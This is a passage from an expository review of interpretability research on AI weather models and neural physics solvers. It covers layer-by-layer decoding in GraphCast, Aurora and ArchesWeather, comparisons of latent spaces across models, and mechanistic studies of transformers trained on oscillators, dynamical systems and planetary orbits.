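They also mixed the two experts' outputs instead of their weights. On the dam break this gave the same overall error, 0.133. Such agreement is what we would expect if the experts' weights differ only slightly. If f is the network's output, θ₀ its original weights and δ a small change to them, then

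f(θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jδ

where J is a fixed matrix for a given input. Mixing weights then has nearly the same effect as mixing outputs. Using one set of weights is cheaper than running both experts, but the gain on the dam break doesn't require any special structure in the weights.

These weight directions also differ from the latent directions in Walrus and GraphCast. Wang and colleagues created them by training the experts on different physical values, whereas a latent direction is supposed to describe something the network already does. The weights stay fixed during a forecast, so the network never moves along a weight direction by itself. The study shows that nearly linear changes in the weights can adapt a solver to a new diffusivity or viscosity, but it doesn't show that the original network represents either property in its latent state.

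## How a forecast takes shape from block to block, and whether models agree

Intermediate decoding runs a model's own decoder on the latent state at each depth to see what forecast it can produce. Unlike steering, which tests how altering the latent state affects the forecast, it leaves the state unchanged. Beylich and colleagues applied the method to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather and found that the decoded forecasts progressed similarly with depth in all three. Craig and colleagues go further and propose that AI weather models share one description of the atmosphere, which might amount to a new set of physical equations.

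### From the logit lens to intermediate decoding

The method comes from language models. These end with a matrix U that turns the final state into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this last step early, to the state h after an intermediate layer:

scores = U · norm(h)

where norm rescales the state as the model itself does. Since every layer adds an increment to the state, this amounts to setting all the remaining increments to zero. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions approach the final answer fairly steadily with depth. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens is much less reliable in other models. In one version of GPT-Neo it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In two other models, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the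 input token.

They give two reasons. The remaining increments may be far from zero on average, so leaving them out shifts the state away from the values that the last step normally receives. The network may also represent the same property along different directions at different depths. The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

scores = U · norm(Ah + b)

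The vector b stands in for the average of the missing increments, and A changes the coordinates. Belrose and colleagues fitted A and b to the model's final predictions rather than to the true next tokens, so that training would not reward the lens for learning anything the model had not.

Beylich and colleagues call their version of this map a translator. If X(i) is the latent state after block i, the translator estimates the final state as

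X̂ = W_i X(i) + b_i

and the decoder turns X̂ into weather. In GraphCast, W_i is a matrix of 512 by 512 numbers, and the same matrix applies at every mesh node. The researchers ran the model through the whole of 2020 and adjusted each W_i and b_i to reduce the squared difference between X̂ and the model's actual final state. The 1,170 global states in the training set contain about 48 million node vectors, which is plenty for the roughly 263,000 numbers in each translator. Without translators, the decoded maps showed traces of the mesh or the attention windows, and some variables had impossibly large values.

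Aurora and ArchesWeather change resolution partway through, so one affine map is not enough. Beylich and colleagues use up to three translators in sequence and keep the network's own upsampling steps and skip connections between them. A forecast decoded from the middle of Aurora therefore also uses some later parts of the network and fine detail that the skip connections carry over from the first stage.

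### Each block improves the forecast

Beylich and colleagues decoded 48 forecasts, four from the tenth day of each month in 2020, and compared them with ERA5. They divided each squared error by that of a persistence forecast, which assumes that the weather will not change. A forecast with a relative error of 1 is therefore no better than persistence.

Almost every block reduced the overall loss in all three models. The exception was block 6 of Aurora, the last of its first stage, which made the forecast slightly worse in every run. The loss fell roughly linearly in GraphCast and Aurora. In ArchesWeather, the last four blocks, where the network works at full resolution again, reduced the loss especially strongly. Within each stage, the early blocks reduced it most.

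The variables also improved in a similar order across the three models. The height of the 500 hPa surface and the pressure at sea level were already fairly accurate before the first block and improved quickly, while humidity improved most near the end. Temperature two metres above the ground was an exception. Before the first block, it was the best-predicted variable in GraphCast and the worst in the other two models. Beylich and colleagues suggest this is because GraphCast receives incoming sunlight as an input, which helps it predict the daily cycle.

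The largest single improvement came before any processor block. When the researchers passed the encoder's output through a translator and straight to the decoder, the error was already well below that of a persistence forecast.

| Measure | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error without the processor, most variables | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5–0.85 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Correlation with the full model's predicted change, 500 hPa geopotential | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
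| The same for two-metre temperature | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

In the maps, Rossby waves, the large meanders of the mid-latitude winds, had moved downstream. GraphCast and Aurora also reproduced the twice-daily tide in atmospheric pressure. Mesh nodes exchange no information until the processor runs, but Beylich and colleagues point out that the encoder receives two successive states, some local context, and the time and place, which may be enough to predict regular patterns.

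### How much the translator contributes

Part of this skill could come from the translator. GraphCast's final state is

X(16) = X(i) + (the increments of all the remaining blocks)

and a translator trained to match the left side has to estimate those increments from X(i). It will do so as far as an affine map can. A decoded forecast therefore shows how much of the final forecast one affine step can extract from the state, which may be more than the state itself already contains.

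For a regular wave, an affine step is enough to make a perfect forecast. Suppose that the height Z at one place rises and falls as a wave passes, and that the wave advances by an angle θ every six hours. Then

Z(t + 6 h) = 2 cos θ · Z(t) − Z(t − 6 h)

If the wave has an amplitude of 100 m, θ is 30 degrees, and the two input heights are 0 m and 50 m, the formula gives 1.73 × 50 − 0, or 87 m, which is correct. The translator could therefore make this prediction even if the encoder only stored the two inputs. Real waves of different lengths advance at different speeds, so one set of weights can't fit them all perfectly, but this calculation could explain much of the downstream shift in the maps. Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoded state "already constitutes a first prediction", but their experiment shows only that a prediction is easy to compute from that state.

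Several choices limit what the translators can add. They are affine, so they can't multiply the wind by a temperature gradient. They use the same parameters at every position, so they can't learn local climates separately, and they receive one position at a time, so they can't use information from distant nodes. Following Belrose and colleagues, the researchers also trained them on the model's final state instead of on ERA5. This is a limited safeguard because the final state contains the full forecast, and learning to match it still teaches a translator to forecast.

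The finding that blocks improve the forecast is better supported than the finding about the encoder. Every depth gets the same kind of translator, so when the error falls from one block to the next, the translator can recover more of the forecast from the later state. This doesn't show that the block computed anything complicated, because the error would also fall if the block only copied in the vectors of neighbouring nodes, giving the translator more information.

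The test forecasts come from the same year as the translators' training data, so most of the 48 were probably also training examples. This overlap is unlikely to matter much, because the translators have few adjustable numbers and were trained on many vectors. The paper's main text also reports neither a random-weights control nor an intervention, which is a larger gap. To check the encoder result, a researcher could pass the weather through an untrained encoder and fit a translator from its output to the trained model's final state. If the decoded forecast were nearly as good as with the trained encoder, the encoder's training would explain little of the result.

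In language models, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the latent state that most influenced the lens, removed them from the model's own state, and ran the remaining layers. These directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output, so the lens was relying on information that the model also used. The equivalent for GraphCast would be to find the directions after block 8 that most affect the decoded height field and remove them during a forecast.

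### From large scales to small ones

To see what each block adds, Beylich and colleagues subtracted each decoded forecast from the next. In GraphCast, the first blocks made smooth, broad changes of up to about 300 m²/s² in the 500 hPa geopotential, or about 31 m in height. Late blocks made finer changes of up to about 40 m²/s², or 4 m. Along the fronts south of Greenland and Iceland, early blocks changed the wind in long bands, and several later blocks strengthened these bands.

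The researchers measured the scale of these changes by wavenumber ℓ, roughly the number of complete waves that fit around the Earth. If P(ℓ) is the power of a change at each wavenumber, its average wavenumber is

centroid = Σ ℓ P(ℓ) / Σ P(ℓ)

The table lists the centroids of the first and last changes. The encoder and decoder alone make the first change. A centroid of 13 corresponds to waves about 3,100 km long, and one of 71 to waves about 560 km long.

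| Variable | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa geopotential | 13 to 71 | 27 to 107 | 12 to 25 |
| East–west wind at 10 m | 50 to 69 | 72 to 357 | 18 to 37 |

The progression is smooth in GraphCast. In the other two models, the changes become large again at the start of each stage and then shrink, and in Aurora they also jump back to larger scales when the network reaches its coarsest resolution. Aurora's final value of 357 for wind may come from its patches rather than from weather. Each patch is one degree wide, so a pattern repeated in every patch would have a wavenumber of 360. Beylich and colleagues observed a fine checkerboard at the scale of single patches in some of Aurora's changes.

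They attribute this order to the training loss. Most atmospheric variance is at large scales, so they argue that a model trained to reduce its error should correct those scales first. But training scores only the finished forecast, so a network that reached the same forecast by adding small details before broad changes would get the same score.

The translators could also explain why the decoded maps look smooth. Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues, in *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models*, show why an ideally trained model produces smooth forecasts. It predicts the average of all the states that could follow the present one, and details it cannot predict cancel in the average. The same reasoning applies to a translator fitted by squared error. It can estimate the broad pattern of the final state from an early state, but not the fine detail, so it leaves the detail out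 and the decoded map looks smooth regardless of what the block was doing.

Craig and colleagues give the best reply to this objection. They calculated the centroid in latent space and found the same progression in three versions of GraphCast. They report that Aurora also moves from large scales to small ones. The order therefore seems to be a property of the networks, though the decoded maps may exaggerate it.

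### Balance at each depth

Beylich and colleagues also tested whether the decoded forecasts were in geostrophic balance, using the ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind and the ratio of divergence to vorticity. Divergence measures how fast air spreads out horizontally, and in balanced flow it is small compared with vorticity. The complete forecasts of all three models were about as balanced as ERA5 data smoothed to match each model's level of detail.

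They then separated large scales (ℓ up to 20) from smaller ones. At large scales, both ratios were 0.2 or less from the earliest blocks onward, except that ArchesWeather's wind ratio began at 0.3 and reached 0.2 only in the last stage. At smaller scales, both ratios fell by about 30% during processing. The wind ratio ended close to ERA5's, and the divergence ratio ended lower than ERA5's.

Beylich and colleagues infer that large-scale balance is intrinsic to the forecast and not a later correction. For GraphCast and ArchesWeather, early balance is almost guaranteed because both models add their predicted change to the current weather, which comes from ERA5 and is already balanced. If the decoder returned zero everywhere, the forecast would be exactly as balanced as ERA5. Aurora is a better test because it has to produce the full state, and its large scales were also balanced early.

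The result for smaller scales is more informative for the same reason. Since GraphCast starts from a balanced state, its early changes must disturb the balance, and the later ones restore it. Researchers could test this more directly by checking whether each block's changes are balanced on their own. The geostrophic formula is linear, so when a block changes the slope of a pressure surface, the wind change needed to balance it is the same whatever weather the model adds it to.

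### Why depth is not time

A numerical model and a neural network both build a forecast through a long sequence of updates, so one could read each block of the network as a short time step. On that reading, each of GraphCast's 16 blocks would cover 22.5 minutes of weather, each of Aurora's 48 blocks 7.5 minutes, and each of ArchesWeather's 32 blocks 45 minutes.

Information travels too far in GraphCast to fit the idea that each block advances the forecast by 22.5 minutes. Its longest edges carry information about 7,000 km in one block, which would mean a speed of more than 5 km/s, about 15 times the speed of sound. The order of the changes doesn't fit either. A numerical model advances all the scales it resolves together, so halfway through a six-hour forecast it holds a complete three-hour forecast, with fronts and storms as well as broad waves. The AI models make most of their large-scale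 changes early and most of their fine changes late. From block 8 onward, GraphCast's cyclone features also match the storm's position six hours ahead better than its present one, whereas a three-hour forecast would match both about equally.

Intermediate decoding can't show whether successive blocks move the forecast forward in time, because each translator is trained to predict the state at the end of the interval. It would turn a three-hour forecast inside the network into an attempt at a six-hour one. ERA5 has hourly data, so researchers could train probes at each depth to predict the weather one, two, three and more hours ahead. If the blocks did move the forecast forward in time, the hour that the probes predict best would increase steadily from block to block.

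Depth is more like the number of rounds in an iterative solver, which starts with a guess and keeps correcting it. Beylich and colleagues favour this view, called iterative refinement, over the view that a deep network is a collection of many short paths that each contribute separately. The falling error and the repeated changes along fronts support iterative refinement, but a state with a lower decoded error is not necessarily more useful to the next block.

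A starting guess can be closer to the solution without helping a solver reach it sooner. In *Transferability of Learned States in Neural PDE Solvers*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to supply starting guesses for conventional iterative solvers. For one set of diffusion problems, the networks' guesses had a relative error of about 0.17, compared with 1 for a guess of zero. Yet conjugate gradients, a standard method, needed 288 iterations on average from the networks' guesses and 280 from zero. The networks' guesses also violated the equations more than seven times as badly as zero did. With a version of the method that first rescales the problem, the same guesses saved about one iteration out of 58.

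Violating the equations is only one cause. They also compared pairs of accurate guesses, with errors of at most 5%, in which one guess was better on all three measures of initial error. In about 24% of these pairs, the better guess needed more rounds of conjugate gradients than the other. How useful a state is depends on the procedure that continues from it. In GraphCast that procedure is the remaining blocks, so the direct way to measure what block 5 contributes is to skip it, run blocks 6 to 16, and see how much worse the forecast becomes.

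### Latent vectors as interacting particles

Craig and colleagues take the analogy with physical equations further. With more blocks and smaller increments, the update rule becomes

dX_n/ds = v(X_1, …, X_N, s)

where s is depth, X_n is the latent vector at mesh node n, which they treat as the position of a particle, and v is the particle's velocity. The particle is not a parcel of air. The mesh node stays at its place on the globe, and only its latent vector moves.

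The particles interact because messages or attention make each velocity depend on the other vectors. All of them follow the same rule, since the network uses the same weights at every position. If there are enough of them, we can stop tracking individuals and describe only their density α in latent space, which obeys

∂α/∂s + ∇·(αv) = 0

In this equation, particles move around but never appear or vanish. Physicists use similar equations for a thin plasma, in which each charged particle responds to the combined field of all the others and rarely collides with any of them. Mathematicians call such systems McKean–Vlasov dynamics. According to the slides, the link to neural networks is rigorous only for certain toy models.

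Unlike in such a system, a node in GraphCast receives messages only from the nodes that share an edge with it. Two nodes with identical latent vectors but different neighbours will therefore move differently, but the density α records only how many particles are at each point in latent space, not where they are on the globe. The description could still work if every vector encodes its node's location precisely enough. GraphCast receives latitude and longitude, but nobody has shown that its vectors keep them in the form this theory requires.

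Craig and colleagues suppose that the particles move towards the minimum of a learned free energy, in which case the increments should shrink with depth. GraphCast's decoded changes shrink from about 300 to 40 m²/s², but ArchesWeather's grow strongly again in its last four blocks, and Aurora's grow at the start of each stage. Craig and colleagues could propose a separate free energy for each stage, but their hypothesis would then rule out much less.

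Craig and colleagues present the progression from large scales to small as evidence for this flow. The evidence is indirect because it depends on a separate hypothesis in their slides, that the largest steps correspond to the largest scales. Many other iterative procedures would also make large-scale corrections first.

Applying GraphCast's last block a second time would test whether the latent state has reached a minimum, even if the free energy is unknown. Particles at a minimum stay where they are, so the second application should barely change the state. If it moved the state as far as the first did, the network would be stopping partway along a path, before reaching equilibrium.

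### Measuring agreement between models

Craig and colleagues base their claim of a common description on two comparisons. In one, they calculated the global error of each model's five-day forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential and correlated these errors between models. The AI models' errors correlated more strongly with one another than with those of conventional models.

The other compares latent spaces. GraphCast and Aurora have vectors of different lengths with unrelated axes, so comparing the numbers directly would be meaningless. But researchers can compare which vectors are similar within each model. If K(n, m) is the inner product of vectors n and m in one model and L(n, m) is the inner product of the corresponding vectors in another, they can check whether K and L are high for the same pairs. Rotating either latent space leaves these products unchanged.

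Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, correlates K with L over all pairs after subtracting averages. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, however, most pairs of vectors are nearly perpendicular, so most of the comparison involves pairs that are not similar in either model. The nearest-neighbour version, CKNNA, keeps only pairs that are close. Let A(K, L) be the sum of K(n, m) × L(n, m), with averages subtracted, over all pairs in which m is among the k nearest neighbours of n in both models. Then

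CKNNA = A(K, L) / √(A(K, K) × A(L, L))

If all neighbours were equally similar, this score would be the share of neighbours that the two models have in common. With k = 10, a score of 0.5 would then mean that five of a vector's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

Craig and colleagues calculated CKNNA with ten neighbours at single locations in January 2020, using the states after the last block. In preliminary results presented in slides, they found scores of about 0.95 between versions of GraphCast. Between GraphCast and Aurora, scores were about 0.5 in the winter mid-latitudes and 0.8 in the tropics. For comparison, they cite values of 0.03 to 0.55 between models of molecular structure (up to 0.85 for similar designs) and 0.06 to 0.22 between language and vision models.

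The weather scores look high beside these comparisons, but the weather models receive the same fields, and the weather at one place or time closely resembles the weather nearby or a few hours later. Any two models that preserve their input will therefore agree on many of these neighbours. Using a single month removes the seasonal cycle that Kasteleyn and Lucic found to dominate Aurora's latent space, but the daily cycle remains, and its regularity may help to explain the high score in the tropics. Researchers could measure this effect by calculating CKNNA between each model and the raw weather fields, and between untrained copies of the two models.

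### Shared physics or shared data

If the models agree more than their input explains, they could have found the same physical description, or they could have learned the same regularities from the same data, since ERA5 is central to the training of both GraphCast and Aurora.

Selz and colleagues' argument about ideal training supports the second explanation. Two models that both predict the average next state, given the same data, will make the same forecasts however they compute them. (Aurora is trained on absolute error, which favours the median over the average, but the two are often close.) The state after the last block contains everything the decoder needs for the forecast, so models with similar forecasts will tend to have similar neighbours there. Agreement at the last block is therefore weak evidence that the models share a computation, and agreement halfway through the processor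 would be stronger evidence.

AI weather models forecast surprisingly well, lack the butterfly effect, and can even learn to predict past weather from present weather with considerable skill. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) traces these shared traits to coarse-graining in their training data, the loss of small, fast motions and of some variables when people turn the atmosphere into a dataset. The same traits appear in networks trained on a general circulation model and on the Lorenz system, a much simpler set of equations. When the researchers reduced the coarse-graining, the networks behaved more like physical models but became less accurate. AI weather models can thus have correlated errors because their training data lack the same information. The study concludes that the models do more than interpolate, because they implicitly learn a physical relation, how the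 missing small scales affect the large ones.

If the models represent physics in the same way, they should also respond similarly to a physical disturbance. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tests four models, including GraphCast and Aurora, by inserting temperature or wind data into a running forecast. A model that has learned the balances between temperature, pressure and wind should use the inserted field to correct the others. GraphCast responded very differently from the other models. In one comparison, the insertion worsened its forecasts in three of four latitude bands. This is evidence against all four models representing physics in the same way, but GraphCast's errors grow quickly in long runs even without any insertion, which makes some of its results harder to interpret.

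To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the physics and the data independently. They could train the same architecture separately on ERA5, on a simulation of a different climate that obeys the same equations, and on artificial weather. The artificial weather would match ERA5's averages and correlations in space and time but follow no equations of motion. They could then run all the models on the same test data and compute CKNNA between them at several depths.

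| Models compared | If they share a description of the physics | If they share regularities of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Different designs, both trained on ERA5 | high agreement | high agreement |
| Same design, ERA5 and a different climate with the same equations | high agreement | lower agreement |
| Same design, ERA5 and artificial weather with the same statistics | lower agreement | high agreement |

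Craig and colleagues' comparison of GraphCast with Aurora belongs in the first row, where both explanations predict the same result, so it can't show which one is right. The score of 0.95 between versions of GraphCast can't either, because those versions share their main dataset and most of their design.

A stricter test than a similarity score would be to pass one model's latent state to another. Belrose and colleagues describe earlier work on model stitching, in which researchers used an affine map to join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another and lost little performance. A researcher could map GraphCast's latent state into Aurora's halfway through and let Aurora's remaining blocks finish the forecast. As with the translators, the affine map might do some of the forecasting itself, so success would count as agreement only if the same experiment failed with an untrained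 GraphCast.

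## Circuits: whether networks carry out a known numerical method

Two networks can have similar latent states and make similar forecasts but compute them in different ways. To find out how a network computes them, researchers look for circuits. A feature is a direction in the latent state that responds to particular weather, and a circuit includes the steps by which the network computes that direction and uses it. To describe the circuit for GraphCast's cyclone feature, researchers would need to identify which blocks build up the feature, what wind, pressure and humidity information those blocks use, and which blocks turn the feature into lower pressure in the forecast.

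The basic tool is activation patching. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it, the researcher replaces the activations of a set of components S during a run and measures how much a score M of the output changes:

importance of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

The replacement values usually come from a run on an altered input, though some researchers use zeros or averages. Suppose M is the fall in a storm's central pressure, and GraphCast forecasts a fall of 30 hPa, but only 12 hPa when a researcher replaces block 5's increment near the storm with the increment from a calm day. The importance of that increment is then 18 hPa. This shows that block 5 does something important near the storm, but not what it computes or which later block uses the result. To find the block that uses it, the researcher has to replace the increment in the input to one later block at a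 time. GraphCast's 16 blocks form 120 pairs of an earlier and a later block, and in each pair the earlier block can pass the later one information about many quantities at many places.

### How far the work on weather models has got

As of late 2026, there was no known circuit analysis of a weather model or a pretrained PDE solver. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied a single block of Walrus, so their results can't show how one block's output feeds into the next. *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?* (2025) argues that principled research on how neural operators learn is also lacking.

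MacMillan and Ouellette call their cyclone feature "a building block for future circuit analyses". The next steps they describe are to find the other features that change it, and then the input fields that change those features. They also point out that their method leaves out the 512-number vector that GraphCast keeps for each of its 327,660 mesh edges. These vectors carry information from block to block, just as the node vectors do, so a circuit traced only through the nodes could miss part of the computation. Storing the edge vectors takes far more space because there are eight times as many edges as nodes.

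Gu and Last come closest to a circuit. They chose one feature associated with convection and one associated with low-level vorticity, both after block 8, and changed them in forecasts of seven rapidly intensifying cyclones. They compared each feature's activation f with its typical value on storm-free days, f_normal, and rescaled only the excess:

f′ = f + (α − 1) × max(f − f_normal, 0)

An α of 0 removes the excess and an α of 2 doubles it. Removing it reduced the forecast fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. Other features that are active equally often had a median effect of less than 0.1 hPa, so the forecasts depend on the convection and vorticity features.

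They then doubled groups of three such features in a forecast of Hurricane Ida and measured the cyclone feature. After 48 hours, its total activation was 163 with stronger convection features and 190 with stronger vorticity features, compared with about 115 in the unchanged forecast. All these features are in the same latent state, after block 8, so none of them can influence another within a forecast step. Instead, the altered features deepen the storm, the deeper storm becomes the next input, and the first eight blocks respond to it. Lowering the pressure in the input by hand would probably raise the cyclone feature too. To test for a connection inside the network, a researcher could remove a vorticity feature after block 4 and measure the cyclone feature after block 8 of the same step.

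It is also unclear what the later blocks do with the convection feature. Amplifying it reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51% when Gu and Last chose the best factor for each storm in hindsight. When they chose each storm's factor using the other storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the unmodified forecast. Someone who knew how the later blocks use this feature could work out the right factor in advance.

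### A solver simple enough to check

Even with a complete map of the connections, a researcher would have to recognise the method they carry out. *Numerical Neural Operator* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that trained neural operators may mimic the numerical schemes that generated their training data. It uses this idea to derive a new architecture from a numerical scheme, which doesn't test whether existing networks behave this way. The heat equation shows what such a test would involve:

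∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the temperature along a rod and κ measures how readily heat spreads. The simplest solver updates the temperature at each grid point i using its two neighbours:

new u(i) = u(i) + r [u(i−1) − 2u(i) + u(i+1)], with r = κΔt/Δx²

If r is 0.25, the new temperature is an average with weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). These weights are called the stencil. A spike of 16 degrees at one point becomes 4, 8, 4 after one step and 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 after two. Two steps are therefore equivalent to one step with the wider stencil (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16.

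A one-layer linear convolution outputs a weighted sum of neighbouring values, with the same weights everywhere. When trained on pairs of states one step apart, it learns the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). If the pairs are two steps apart and the network has at least five weights, it learns the five-point stencil. Only one set of weights fits varied data exactly, so the trained weights show which method the network uses.

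With two layers, the weights can hide it. Suppose that the first layer computes two numbers at each point. One is p, the temperature after one step. The other is q, half the difference between the right and left neighbours, with stencil (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The second layer applies (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) to p and ignores q. Now let the first layer compute p + q and p − q instead, and let the second layer apply (0.125, 0.25, 0.125) to both. The q's cancel, so the output is the same for every input. But the weights in the first layer are now

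p + q: (−0.25, 0.5, 0.75)

p − q: (0.75, 0.5, −0.25)

Neither is the heat stencil, because each favours one side and diffusion has no preferred direction. To recover p, a researcher would have to find the direction (0.5, 0.5) in the hidden state.

Finding p would still not prove that the network takes two steps, because another network could copy the three temperatures u(i−1), u(i) and u(i+1) in its first layer and apply the whole five-point stencil in its second. A linear probe would recover p perfectly from the copies, even though this network never computes p. An intervention can distinguish the two networks. In the two-step network, changing the hidden state without changing p never affects the output. In the copying network, adding 1 to the outer copies at one point and subtracting 1 from the middle copy also leaves p unchanged, because 0.25 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0. But if the second layer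 gives those three copies weights of 4/16, 6/16 and 4/16, the output at that point changes by (4 − 6 + 4)/16, or 0.125.

Doubling the interval between training examples also changes the learned stencil from three points to five, even though κ and the equation stay the same. If the solver had covered that interval in one double-length step instead of two, r would be 0.5 and the network would learn (0.5, 0, 0.5), which turns the spike into 8, 0, 8. The weights therefore reflect the solver and its time step as much as the physics.

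This makes it hard to know which method to look for in a large model. The simplest weather schemes need about 40 steps to cover six hours. Applying the three-point stencil 40 times is equivalent to applying a single stencil 81 points wide, and training doesn't require a network to build the wide stencil from 40 narrow ones. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald note that Walrus's shear-flow data come from a spectral solver, which represents each field as a sum of waves and calculates its slopes from all the grid points at once. A network that imitated this solver would not use a local stencil at all.

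### The harmonic oscillator

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, made an early attempt to identify a numerical method inside a trained transformer. They chose the harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring:

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0

where x is the position, ω₀ sets the frequency and γ the damping. With v as the velocity, the equation becomes d/dt (x, v) = A(x, v), in which A is a 2 × 2 matrix made from ω₀ and γ. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers, to predict the next position and velocity from the earlier ones. The frequency and the time step varied from series to series, so a network had to infer them from the data it was given.

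They considered three methods. A linear multistep method combines the rates of change at several earlier times. A Taylor expansion uses higher derivatives at the latest time. The matrix exponential multiplies the latest state by e^(AΔt), which gives the exact answer. The methods differ most over long steps. For an undamped oscillator with ω₀ = 1 that starts at x = 1 and v = 0, the exact state after a quarter of a period is x = 0 and v = −1, while a third-order Taylor expansion gives x = −0.23 and v = −0.92. Some steps in the training data lasted almost a full period, where the approximations fail badly.

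Each method requires an intermediate, a quantity that is neither an input nor an output. The intermediate is AΔt for the multistep method, powers of AΔt for the Taylor expansion, and e^(AΔt) for the exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for four signs that a network uses an intermediate. The table gives their summary scores for the undamped oscillator.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
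|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the intermediate | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| More accurate networks encode it better | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| It explains the variance of a hidden state | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| The network still works when its hidden state is rebuilt from the intermediate | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The last row gives the share of the 25 networks whose predictions were still better than guessing the average, which is a weak test. In a harder test on two networks, the researchers changed the time step inside the intermediate and checked whether the prediction changed to match. The matrix exponential again did best, and they conclude that the transformers likely use it. The other two methods' scores may be by-products of the matrix exponential, because artificial hidden states built from e^(AΔt) alone gave similar scores.

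Finding the entries of e^(AΔt) in the hidden state doesn't show that the network worked out A and then took an exponential. This matrix turns each state into the next, so any accurate network has to behave as if it multiplied by it. The network could have estimated the entries directly from earlier pairs of states, as in a regression. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) notes that what transformers do in a related regression task can be expressed as a single step of gradient descent. It raises the question of which algorithm they use for dynamical systems but doesn't pursue it.

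The three candidates also leave out a simpler rule, the one that lets an affine translator predict a regular wave from two successive heights. For an undamped oscillator, this rule computes the next position by multiplying the latest position by 2 cos(ω₀Δt) and subtracting the position before it, without using the velocity. The coefficient is the sum of two entries of e^(AΔt), so a probe for the matrix exponential would also do fairly well on a network that used this rule.

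The evidence is much weaker for damped springs. The matrix exponential explains 0.16 of the variance, compared with 0.78 without damping, and all three methods together explain less than a quarter. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the network may use a method they did not consider, or that it needs less precision because the motion dies away. They also found that a transformer trained only on springs that oscillate as they slow down could predict springs that return to rest without oscillating. The formulas for the two cases differ, so the network seems to have learned something common to both, but nobody has identified it.

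### Learning a system from its recent past

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) reduced the network to a single attention layer, which let them identify what such a layer cannot do. One attention head averages earlier values with positive weights that add up to one. The rule for the oscillator needs coefficients of opposite signs, for example 1.73 and −1 when each step covers 30 degrees of the cycle. A single head can't produce these, and Duthé and colleagues found that it smooths such systems too much. A transformer that predicts oscillations well must therefore also use something else, such as more heads or the layers that follow attention. Results of this kind can rule out some circuits before anyone examines a trained network.

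Duthé and colleagues found that when a network sees only some of a nonlinear system's variables, attention helps to reconstruct the missing ones. For instance, a pendulum's velocity can be worked out from two successive positions. Using several past values of one variable in place of the full state is called delay embedding.

Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, found signs of the same strategy in two-layer transformers. They trained the networks on a single variable of one system, then used them to forecast a different system without further training. The forecasts beat simple baselines such as predicting the average.

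One proposal is that the network first uses delay embedding to work out the current state, then predicts from what followed similar states earlier in the series. If a state has occurred ten times and the variable rose after eight of them, the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to a rise. A full table of such probabilities approximates the transfer operator. This method needs no derivatives and no equation of motion.

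There are three main pieces of evidence. The number of past values that best explained the predictions grew with the dimension of the new system, even though the network saw only one variable. The transition probabilities implied by the network's forecasts gave roughly the right time scales. The error fell in inverse proportion to the length of the series, as expected if the network is counting.

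The first result is the strongest, because Bao and colleagues also found a matching change in the attention patterns. For the other two, they compared only outputs. Any method that forecasts accurately will imply nearly correct transition probabilities, and fitting a fixed set of equations to the series would typically improve at the same rate. Earlier research showed that two-layer transformers can implement counting circuits, but Bao and colleagues did not trace one in their own networks.

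GraphCast can't count transitions in this way, because it receives only two states at each forecast step. Walrus receives more snapshots, with many tokens in each, so it could in principle collect these statistics across the flow.

### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence lists the positions of the bodies at regular intervals, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. On new systems, the model's predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999.

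Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on small new tasks and examined how it generalised, without looking at its internals. They call this method an inductive bias probe. A network that tracks masses, positions and velocities should quickly learn simple functions of them and give similar answers for orbits in similar states. On 100 such tasks, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

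They then trained it to predict the gravitational force,

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Given the true forces for 1% of the data from our own solar system, it still predicted the rest poorly. For a larger set of systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true state. They conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

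However, the force is an unfair target because it depends on the planet's mass, which the transformer had little chance of inferring. Gravity accelerates heavy and light planets equally, and the simulations left out the pull between planets, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The comparison model was given the mass. Acceleration would have been a better target because it depends only on the star's mass and the planet's distance from it. Not knowing the planet's mass can't explain the whole failure, though, because it would not hide the effect of distance.

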